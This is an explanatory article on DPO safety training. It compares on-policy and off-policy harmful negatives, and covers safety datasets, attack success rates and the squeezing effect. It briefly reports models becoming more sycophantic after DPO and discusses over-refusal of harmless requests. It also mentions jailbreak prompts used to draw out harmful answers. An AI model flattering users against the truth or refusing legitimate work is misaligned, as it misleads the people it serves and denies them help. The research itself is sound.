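# On-policy and off-policy negative examples in safety preference training

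## What is a negative example in safety preference training, and what makes it on-policy?

Safety preference training is a late stage in training a chat model. Developers collect risky requests and pair each one with a better response, called the chosen response, and a worse one, called the rejected response or negative. The prompt and its two ranked responses form a preference pair. Developers then adjust the model so that the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

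Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is away. The chosen response might read "I can't help with entering someone else's home without permission." The rejected response would be a working guide to opening the lock. This is the negative example, which training pushes the model away from. It is on-policy if the model being trained generates it, at or near its current state, and off-policy if it comes from another model, an old dataset, a human writer or a template.

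Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested six models and found that each resisted harmful requests better after training on pairs made entirely of its own responses than on pairs that included responses from people or other models. But self-generated pairs differ from the alternatives in more than their negatives. The two responses also match each other in style, a reward model has usually decided which one is safer, and some methods keep sampling new responses during training. These differences make it hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the negatives themselves.

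### From imitation to preference pairs

Preference pairs are normally used after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. SFT on refusals makes refusals more likely, but its loss function has no term for the harmful answer.

The older way of using pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual pipeline in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first train a reward model, a separate model that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ for prompt $x$. They fit the scores to human choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. They then train the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning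 algorithm. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), PPO learns from responses that the current model has just produced, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a dataset fixed in advance.

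DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as RLHF: maximise reward, minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from its starting point. The best possible model under that objective, $\pi^*$, has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and only probabilities remain. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response $y$. The loss that training minimises is then

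$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l).$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response ("w" for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for losing). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$ after prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens.
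- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model from which training starts.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the price of moving away from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to it.

The remaining symbol, $m$, is the margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The margin starts at zero, and training is meant to widen it. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

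The loss depends only on this gap. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and consider two imaginary training runs on the lock question. The first raises the log-probability of the refusal by 20 and leaves that of the harmful guide unchanged. The second lowers the refusal's by 5 and the guide's by 25. The margin is 20 in both runs, so the loss is about 0.13 in both. Yet in the second run the refusal has become roughly 150 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement", and it is common in practice. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a core weakness of DPO in which both responses lose probability, the rejected one more than the chosen one.

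### On-policy as a relation between data and a model

The DPO formula has no term for who wrote the rejected response, $y_l$. A language model can compute a probability for any text, so DPO can run on the model's own samples or on text from any other source. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) distinguish on-policy sampling from a "negative gradient", an update that explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. PPO has both. DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient, while ReST, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate the best of its own samples, has only the on-policy sampling.

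"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training, and text is on-policy only relative to a particular model at a particular moment. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the strictest definition. At training step $t$, a pair is on-policy only if both responses are sampled from the model at step $t$, with the training prompt as the input. Every other pair is off-policy, including pairs sampled from the same model at step 0, because later updates have changed the model.

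Guo and colleagues split the resulting distribution mismatch into two parts. There is an initial shift if the model that wrote the data differs from the model at the start of training. A gradual shift then develops as training changes the model. The original DPO recipe avoids the initial shift by sampling both responses from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues expected many users to use a public dataset instead. If the model that generated the dataset was unavailable, they recommended SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. This narrows the initial shift but doesn't address the gradual one. It also fits the model only to the chosen responses, so the negatives may still be quite unlike what the model would write.

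Some sources of negative examples are more on-policy than others. The most on-policy source is the current checkpoint (a saved state of the model), which PPO samples from throughout training. An earlier checkpoint is the next closest. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the common compromise of sampling one batch before DPO begins and mixing it with off-policy data, which avoids calling a judge during training.

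A response is harder to classify when the same model wrote it under a different prompt. A developer might wrap the lock question in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's refusals, and then store the resulting guide as a response to the plain question. The model wrote the guide, but it might almost never produce it in answer to the plain question. The guide is off-policy by Guo and colleagues' definition.

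Related models, such as a larger sibling from the same family, are further from the policy, followed by unrelated models and then templates, which are fixed wordings that a developer inserts by hand. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using both other models and templates in the safety data for an open model from Nvidia. Both responses in each pair come from a set of five open-source models, and some of the harmful responses come from jailbreak templates.

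This ordering by source is only a rough guide to how likely the model is to produce an example. A template refusal may be very close to what the model would have written anyway, while an answer obtained by jailbreaking the model may be very unlikely under the plain prompt.

### Why papers disagree about the label

Papers draw the line between on-policy and off-policy at different points along this range, so the same data can carry opposite labels. For example, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* applies "on-policy" to responses sampled from the model just before training starts, since its definition extends to a recent checkpoint. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calls such responses off-policy and keeps the word "offline" for responses that came with the dataset. Lambert notes an even looser usage, in which on-policy data may come from any model in the current family. Anyone comparing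 two papers has to check how each one sampled its responses.

*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which concerns hallucination in models that read images, defines a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small constant $\epsilon$, regardless of its source. This definition suits DPO, whose formula uses response probabilities, but a fixed threshold is a problem because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. Guo and colleagues measured how likely GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, found its own summaries and those by PaLM 2 S, a Google model. It gave the PaLM summaries clearly lower probabilities, which confirms that the mismatch is real. But the log-probabilities for both sources lay between about −140 and −100, and a log-probability of −100 means a probability below $10^{-43}$. Even a model's own typical response is therefore extremely unlikely as an exact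 string of words. A usable threshold would have to account for length, for instance by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

Data can become off-policy without changing, because whether it is on-policy depends on both the data and the model being trained. Wang and colleagues trace HH-RLHF, a widely used harmlessness and helpfulness dataset from Anthropic, mainly to a single model with 52 billion parameters. The responses were on-policy for that model when Anthropic collected them. They are off-policy for a Llama or Qwen model trained on them now, and they would have become off-policy for the original model once training had changed it. Iterative DPO, which resamples between rounds, and online DPO, which resamples during training, are meant to keep the data on-policy as the model changes.

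Whether on-policy examples work better can depend on the stage of training as much as on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr in two rounds, with the same automatic judge labelling every pair. In the first round, pairs from a public dataset raised Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, by 12.65 points, while pairs of its own responses raised it by 5.58. After a first round on the dataset, a second round on dataset pairs added only 3.00 points, while one on Zephyr's own responses added 12.51. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from its own responses throughout. These results don't measure safety, but they cast doubt on a general rule that on-policy data is better.

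### Four combinations of sources

Each response in a preference pair can come from the model in training ("own") or from any other source ("other"). With the chosen response's source listed first, the four combinations are own/own, own/other, other/own and other/other.

| Combination (chosen/rejected) | Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| own/own | the model in training | the model in training | Wang and colleagues: a reward model picks the best and worst of the model's own responses |
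| other/own | another source | the model in training | Wang and colleagues: GPT-4o's response against the model's own |
| own/other | the model in training | another source | the model's own refusal against a harmful answer from an old dataset |
| other/other | another source | another source | *Nemotron 3 Nano*: both responses from a set of five open-source models |

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) sets up four such scenarios in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. It treats a response with a starting probability of 0.12 as on-policy and one with a starting probability of 0.02 as off-policy.

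Some datasets fit more than one row. Wang and colleagues pool responses from eleven models and use a reward model to choose among them, so the combination varies from pair to pair. Lambert describes a similar mixture for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers added its own responses to a larger pool. Olmo 3, a later open model, fits the last row. Its chosen responses come from Qwen 3 32B and its rejected ones from the smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

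Experiments on "on-policy" and "off-policy" data often compare own/own pairs with other/other pairs, as Sun and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did, which changes both responses at once. Guo and colleagues also switched from human labels to a language model's labels and drew new samples at every step, so their result can't be attributed to the negative alone. To isolate the effect of the negative, an experiment has to keep the chosen response fixed and change only the rejected one, comparing own/own with own/other, or other/own with other/other.

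An own/own pair can be on-policy and still be mislabeled, with the worse response marked as preferred. Guo and colleagues point out that a reward model is usually trained on other models' responses, so the new responses it judges may differ from those in its training data.

### How experiments measure safety

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The rate depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. They counted only the 5s as successful attacks, so an answer that scored 4 counted as a failed attack.

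They also report a keyword version of ASR, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. The two measures can differ widely. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on human-labelled pairs, ASR was 90% by keyword and 4% by GPT-4o's scores. The measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Llama-2-7B had a keyword ASR of 66% after training on its own responses and 42% after training on the eleven-model pool, but by GPT-4o's scores the rates were 10% and 25%. The small sample adds uncertainty, since with 100 prompts a measured 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

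The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. Razin and colleagues use it on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, where a higher rate is better. The refusal rate is not simply 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR), because a model that changes the subject or produces nonsense has neither refused nor given a harmful answer. A keyword test will still count such a response as a successful attack.

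Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0% but is useless, so a low ASR means little without a measure of refusals on harmless prompts. To address over-refusal, the *Nemotron 3 Nano* data pairs safe prompts with a needless refusal as the rejected response and an ordinary answer as the chosen one.

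## Where do harmful training responses come from?

A developer who needs a harmful answer to the lock question can copy one from a public dataset, prompt a less cautious model for one, construct one using a rule, or sample from the model in training until it produces one. These sources differ in how closely the answer resembles what the model in training would write, who or what labels it harmful, and how reliable that label is.

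### Public datasets

Researchers often take harmful responses from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF. Older models generated the responses in all three datasets, so the negatives are off-policy for almost any model being trained today.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | mostly one 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model | crowdworkers | about 44,000 |
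| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | more than 70 crowdworkers | about 362,000 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 28 annotators working with GPT-4 | about 167,000 |

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and tried to get harmful replies out of it. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which becomes the rejected response in safety training. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons came from a "context-distilled" model, which behaves much like a plain language model prompted with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Another 2,000 came from using a scoring model to pick the best of several samples, usually 16. Anthropic's later RLHF-trained models, the most heavily trained in the project,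 contributed 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness and none on harmlessness.

Each conversation continued from the reply the crowdworker picked, so the prompts in later turns contain harmful text from the old model. For a model trained on these turns now, both the conversation history and the negative response are off-policy.

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the opening questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations, in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, and had Alpaca-7B answer each one several times. Alpaca is an early instruction-following version of Meta's Llama. In the larger release, 55% of the labelled answers were unsafe.

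Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) deliberately avoided chat models when they built the later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They fine-tuned Llama base models on the public Alpaca instructions, so that other researchers could follow how the models' behaviour changed from one training stage to the next. They sampled responses at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common than they are under the model's own probabilities (a temperature of 1). For each first answer, they generated ten more candidates, kept the three least similar to it, and picked one at random from those that weren't garbled. The two responses in a pair can therefore differ a good deal even though closely related models wrote them. Because of the high temperature, some of the text would also be unusual for the Alpaca models themselves at ordinary settings.

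In these datasets, a rejected response may be safe and a chosen one may be harmful. BeaverTails ranks unsafe answers against each other as well as against safe ones. If 55% of answers are unsafe and the two labels in a pair are independent, about 31% of pairs contain two unsafe answers, 20% contain two safe ones, and 49% contain one of each. Answers to the same question probably tend to share a label, which would make mixed pairs rarer. Training on a pair of unsafe answers teaches the model to favour one harmful answer over another, so researchers who want each pair to contain one safe and one harmful answer have to filter by safety label first.

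These older negatives are still in use. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian et al., 2026) pooled five preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and the main harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, totaling 259,000 pairs. DPO on the whole pool cut the average attack success rate on four jailbreak benchmarks from about 25% to 2% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and from about 38% to 26% for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Training on 30,000 pairs selected from the pool to cover varied differences between good and bad responses brought the rates to about 3% and 23%. Off-policy data from old models can therefore make newer models safer, though much of it seems redundant. The experiment did not include self-generated pairs, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

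### A less cautious model as a stand-in

Public datasets don't contain answers to new prompts, so a developer with new risky requests needs another source of harmful answers. A well-aligned chat model may refuse to write them.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, a study of how safety training changes a model's internal activations, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreak prompts. They needed compliant answers as negatives, but Llama-3.1-Instruct tended to refuse some of the prompts. They therefore sampled the negatives from Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B, a more weakly aligned model, which they instructed to comply. The chosen responses were refusals from Llama-3.1-405B, which they instructed to refuse.

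Both responses are off-policy for the 8-billion-parameter model. Hermes belongs to the same extended family, but it is larger and was fine-tuned differently. The 8B model is also not given the instruction that produced the answer during training. The probability that it would write the same text is unknown.

Pan and colleagues also included 1,300 harmless prompts, the same number as the harmful ones. For these they reversed the roles, making a compliant answer the chosen response and a refusal the rejected one. Since each model had its own instruction template, the source of the better answer changed with the type of prompt. A model that only learned to prefer the 405B model's style would do badly on the harmless half of the data. This removes an obvious stylistic shortcut, though not every one. Many datasets leave that shortcut open because their good answers all come from one source and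 their bad answers from another.

Pan and colleagues report that their safety fine-tuning, which used both a supervised method and DPO, lowered the average StrongREJECT score from 0.65 to 0.05, where higher scores mean more harmful answers. Stand-in negatives are therefore compatible with a large safety gain on the kinds of attack that appear in training. The study did not compare them with the trained model's own failures.

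### Negatives built by rule

Some rejected responses are produced without sampling an answer. Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, built negatives for AI agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software. The dataset's risky requests sound innocent, but carrying them out would compromise the user's computer. Halloran used language models to turn entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities into 1,150 such requests, and held back 115 for testing.

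For each risky request in the training set, the chosen response was a fixed refusal message and the rejected response was the attack commands. For each harmless request, the chosen response used the right tool and the rejected one used its opposite, such as writing a file instead of reading it. This produced 4,410 preference pairs.

Halloran then sampled ten responses to every test attack and counted a "strict refusal" only when all ten were refusals. Before training, the best model strictly refused 23.8% of the attacks, and the average was 8.5%. After DPO, the best model strictly refused only about a third, and the average was 6.7%. Yet Halloran also reports an average relative improvement of 87%. These figures could all be correct if models that started near zero made large proportional gains while models with higher rates got worse, but they don't clearly show how much DPO helped.

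After DPO, the mean refusal rate, which counts each of the ten responses separately, was on average nearly four times the strict rate. Testing the same models with one response per prompt would therefore have made them look much safer.

Halloran used the same kind of constructed negative throughout and a fixed message as the chosen response, so the study can't show whether the weak result came from the negatives, the fixed message, or the difficulty of the task. Models already trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used for reasoning, were especially poor at learning to refuse from the same pairs, which suggests that earlier training also matters.

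On-policy negatives would have been easy to collect here. The average strict refusal rate was 8.5%, so for more than 90% of the attacks, at least one response in ten failed to refuse. Sampling would also have shown how the models normally phrase their tool calls, which a bare list of commands may not match.

### The trained model's own unsafe answers

Wang and colleagues used the trained model's own answers as negatives in several set-ups, including the one in which a reward model ranks them. A public dataset still influenced these answers, because the researchers had first fine-tuned every model on 100,000 examples, half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF.

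The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a family of open Japanese–English models. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from each of the two models after SFT and built a separate preference dataset for each model. For safety prompts, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, provided that the best scored above 3 and the gap was at least 1. This is about as on-policy as a dataset built before preference training can be.

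Sampling only yields harmful negatives if the model sometimes gives harmful answers. Suppose that a model does so with probability $p$ on a certain prompt. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each response has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in four samples is about 34%. If each has a 1% chance, it is only 4%, and a developer would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. If all four samples are refusals, a judge can still rank them, but the resulting pair contains no harmful answer. As training makes the model safer, harmful responses become harder to collect.

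The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. At ordinary settings this stays on-policy, since the model itself produced every negative for that prompt. The negatives are unusual outputs, but they are the ones safety training is meant to prevent. Raising the temperature finds them faster but introduces some distribution mismatch. Other sampling settings can make them harder to find. LLM-jp-4's developers used a top-p of 0.95, a common setting that discards the least likely words at each step, roughly the last 5% of the probability. For a model that nearly always refuses, this could remove the rare openings that lead to harmful answers.

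Harder prompts raise $p$ instead of $n$. The answers remain on-policy if training uses the same hard prompts, but not if the developer pairs the answers with plainer versions of the requests.

An earlier or less aligned checkpoint of the same model also gives harmful answers more readily. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) started harmlessness training from assistants trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone. A helpful-only model's answers become off-policy as it learns to refuse, though probably less so than an unrelated model's. Collecting negatives early still takes less sampling because the model fails more often, but the later model may no longer make the same mistakes.

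### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

People often disagree about which of two answers is worse. Ji, Liu and colleagues found that BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on 82% of safe-or-unsafe labels but only 61% of harmlessness rankings. Chance agreement is about 50% for either task. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time. A negative from these datasets is therefore more dependable when the two responses have different safety labels than when only a ranking separates them. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji, Hong and colleagues added GPT-4 to the labelling process because human annotators remained inconsistent even after extensive training.

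Automatic classifiers are cheaper, but their error rates vary widely. On the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged only 0.2% of safe answers but caught 5% of unsafe ones. The dataset's own classifier did best, catching 94% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 8% of safe ones, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data.

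The effect of these error rates depends on how often a source produces harmful answers. In BeaverTails, where 55% of answers are unsafe, a classifier with Llama Guard 2's error rates would be right about 91% of the time when it flagged an answer. If a developer instead drew 1,000 samples from a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the classifier would flag about 9 of the 10 harmful answers and about 106 of the 990 safe ones. More than 90% of the negatives would then be safe answers, and training would push the model away from them. The actual error rates on a refusing model's outputs could be higher or lower; refusals, for example, may be easier to recognise than other safe answers. Still, on-policy negatives from a fairly safe model need a more accurate judge than negatives from a model that often misbehaves, or else a second check.

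Scoring the answers relative to one another doesn't avoid the problem. Under LLM-jp-4's rule, an answer that scores 4 can be the negative example paired with one that scores 5. Training on this pair may improve the quality of safe answers, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid harmful ones.

Some methods use no judge and label answers by their source. Wang and colleagues paired GPT-4o's answers with those of the model being trained, and marked the trained model's answers as rejected even when they were good refusals. Stand-in models carry a similar risk, because a weakly aligned model can refuse despite an instruction to comply, and its refusal becomes the negative example unless someone checks the answers.

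### What model developers report

Nvidia took both responses in each *Nemotron 3 Nano* safety pair from outside models, while LLM-jp-4's developers took both from the model being trained. Other reports describe the preference data only as a whole, so it is harder to tell where any harmful responses came from.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, explains its general method in detail. For each prompt, the developers sampled answers from four models in a larger pool, and for some prompts they paired an answer from Tülu's own SFT model with one from another model. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter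 model had 271,409 pairs. The report lists 19,444 of them as on-policy, meaning that either the chosen or the rejected response came from the SFT model.

The Tülu report's account of preference training names no separate source for harmful negatives, and none of GPT-4o's four ratings measures harm, so responses to risky requests could be labeled wrongly. Ji, Liu and colleagues point out that detailed instructions for making an illegal drug are helpful in the narrow sense of answering the question, but extremely harmful. A judge that rewards helpfulness might prefer these instructions to a refusal, although GPT-4o's safety training might lead it to mark them down anyway. Tülu's developers tested five judges on 10,000 general prompts, and the resulting safety scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. This suggests that the choice of judge has little effect on safety, but it doesn't test whether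 the rating criteria suit risky requests.

In one set of preference pairs for Olmo 3, a later model from the same institute, each pair combines an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model, and no judge is needed. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes a second set, in which a GPT model judges groups of answers that always include some from weaker models, and the worst answer in each group becomes the negative. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs in each set and another 10,000 from multi-turn conversations.

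A rule based on model size would reject whatever the small model wrote in answer to a risky request, even a refusal. It can also affect behaviour that the pairs were never meant to address. The same 2026 paper found that after DPO, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model became more than twice as likely to show sycophantic agreement, going along with the user's view even when it is wrong. Training on the size-based pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than using only the GPT-judged pairs. The two sets differ in more than their labelling, so the result doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, but it does show that the choice of negatives can have such side effects.

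## What does training do with a harmful response the model would never write?

The model being trained might almost never give a harmful answer found in an old dataset. DPO initially gives that answer the same weight as one of the model's own, but its probability is already so low that training can hardly reduce it. The harmful answers the model does give then become rarer only if the refusal takes probability from them, or if lowering the probability of one harmful text also lowers the probability of similar ones.

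### The DPO gradient

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The margin contains four log-probabilities, but the two from the reference model are constants, because that model is frozen. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients, with respect to the parameters $\theta$, of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The chain rule then gives

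$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w-g_l).$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the pair's weight and scales both pushes equally.

Training normally starts from the reference model, so every margin is zero at first and every pair has a weight of $\sigma(0)=1/2$. A rejected response with a log-probability of −500 gets the same weight as one at −50. DPO therefore doesn't initially give on-policy negatives more weight, and any advantage they have must come from how the update affects the model's other responses.

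A pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.12 at a margin of 20 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 50. The margin measures only how far the two responses in the pair have separated. A pair with a foreign negative (one written by another model or a person) can therefore lose nearly all its weight while the model still often gives its own harmful answer.

### A model with four possible answers

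Suppose a model has only four possible answers to the lock question: a refusal, its own usual guide to opening the lock, a foreign guide, and some other reply. It computes a score called a logit for each answer, raises $e$ to the power of each logit, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The total cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another, so the margin depends only on the logits of the chosen and rejected answers. A DPO update raises the chosen answer's logit, lowers the rejected answer's logit by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged.

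The table shows what happens if the update raises the refusal's logit by 1 and lowers the negative's by 1.

| Answer | Before training | After, with the foreign guide as negative | After, with the model's own guide as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.718 |
| Model's own guide | 0.600 | 0.396 | 0.194 |
| Foreign guide | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| Other reply | 0.099 | 0.065 | 0.087 |

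Both updates help, but the model still gives its own guide 40% of the time after the first and 19% after the second. The foreign negative changes only the fourth decimal place of the refusal's probability, which would also have reached 0.538 if the update had raised the refusal's logit without lowering any other.

The DPO loss doesn't register this difference, because the margin is 2 in both cases.

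More training narrows the gap in absolute terms. Once the two logits have moved by 3 instead of 1, the model gives its own guide about 9% of the time if the negative was foreign and 0.5% if the negative was that guide. In this example, on-policy negatives make training faster, but training on the chosen response would eventually suppress the guide without them. Real training runs are short, however, and a harmful answer that appears 9% of the time is still a serious failure.

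The example leaves out generalisation. In a real model, the two guides share words and steps, and both comply with the request, so lowering the probability of the foreign guide may also lower the probability of the model's own. Off-policy negatives depend on this spillover, and its size has to be measured experimentally.

### The squeezing effect

The foreign negative looks merely useless in the table because the push on the refusal accompanies it. Applied alone, the push-down does harm.

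Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$. The gradient of $\log p_k$ with respect to the logits is $1-p_k$ for answer $k$ and $-p_i$ for every other answer. Lowering $\log p_k$ with a gradient step of size 1 therefore subtracts $1-p_k$ from the logit of answer $k$ and adds $p_i$ to each of the others. If $k$ is the foreign guide, its logit falls by 0.999, while the logit of the model's own guide rises by 0.60 and that of the refusal by only 0.30. After rescaling, the probability of the model's own guide rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and that of the refusal falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so training against a harmful answer has made this model more likely to give one.

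This happens because softmax divides each answer's exponentiated logit by the total over all answers. An answer's probability falls if its own logit falls or if the total rises, and the most effective way to raise the total is to raise the logit of the most likely answer. Gradient descent both lowers the penalized answer's logit and raises the most likely answer's logit. It also raises the refusal's logit, but by less, so the refusal's probability falls.

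Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this shift towards the most likely output the "squeezing effect". In a simple model with one output token, a push-down always lowers the target's probability and always raises that of whichever other output was most likely beforehand. The effect tends to be stronger when the target was already unlikely, as foreign negatives often are, and when the model had concentrated its probability on a few outputs, as chat models often do.

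The same step against the model's own guide lowers the guide's probability from 0.60 to 0.44 and raises the refusal's from 0.30 to 0.44. The lost probability again goes mainly to the most likely alternative, which this time is the refusal.

The effect of squeezing on safety therefore depends on what the model already tends to do. If the refusal had started at 0.60 and the model's own guide at 0.30, pushing down the foreign guide would have raised the refusal to 0.68. Squeezing can thus strengthen the refusal in a model that usually refuses. It is most dangerous on prompts where the model usually complies, which safety training most needs to fix.

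Tajwar and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point. They used PPO to train models to produce answers of a certain length, and varied how recently the training responses had been sampled. Fresher samples made learning faster when the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, but made little difference when the reward favoured answers of the usual length. These results suggest that on-policy data matters less when the model already tends to do what the reward favours, although the experiments varied all the samples together and so don't isolate the effect of the negatives.

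### Why the two pushes stop cancelling

The table of DPO updates shows no squeezing because the two halves of the update cancel it. Pushing down the rejected answer adds $p_i$ to every answer's logit and also subtracts 1 from the rejected answer's. Pushing up the chosen answer subtracts $p_i$ from every logit and adds 1 to the chosen answer's. The sum is $+1$ for the chosen answer, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 for the rest.

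A real language model has no single logit for a whole answer. It predicts one token at a time, each based on the text so far. Suppose the refusal begins "I can't" and the foreign guide begins "First, insert". Both opening words follow the same prompt, so the cancellation works there. From the next token on, the contexts differ, because one answer continues from "I" and the other from "First". Training pushes down the guide's continuation after "First" with no matching push in that context, so the squeezing there is not cancelled. The model's shared parameters still connect the two answers, even where their contexts differ.

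Ren tested this explanation with a tiny model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it. The positive and negative training sequences were random and equally long. Training on the positive sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Adding negative updates made them more peaked, even though each negative update was paired with a positive update of equal strength. Ren attributes this to positive updates spreading probability over many different continuations, while negative updates keep moving it to the few tokens the model already rates most likely.

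A similar pattern appeared in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which Ren trained on general preference data. During DPO, the probability of most responses Ren tracked fell, including the chosen responses and unrelated text from outside the training data. The probability rose for a string Ren built from the model's top prediction at each position of the chosen response. This string need not be a sensible answer, and Ren links the concentration on top predictions to the repetitive text that DPO models sometimes produce. Ren first trained the models for ten epochs of SFT, which may have left their predictions unusually peaked and so made the squeezing stronger than in a normal run.

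Training against a rejected response the model would never write can also slightly lower the probability of the chosen responses in many other pairs. Over thousands of pairs, these small effects can outweigh the direct increase that each chosen response gets from its own pair. Ren offers this as an explanation of likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of the chosen response.

If low probability is the problem, making the same negatives more likely before DPO should help. Ren tried this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model with ordinary SFT, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The negatives came from the same source in both runs, so their source can't explain the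 gain. The extra SFT may have had other effects, but it had not produced a better model before DPO began.

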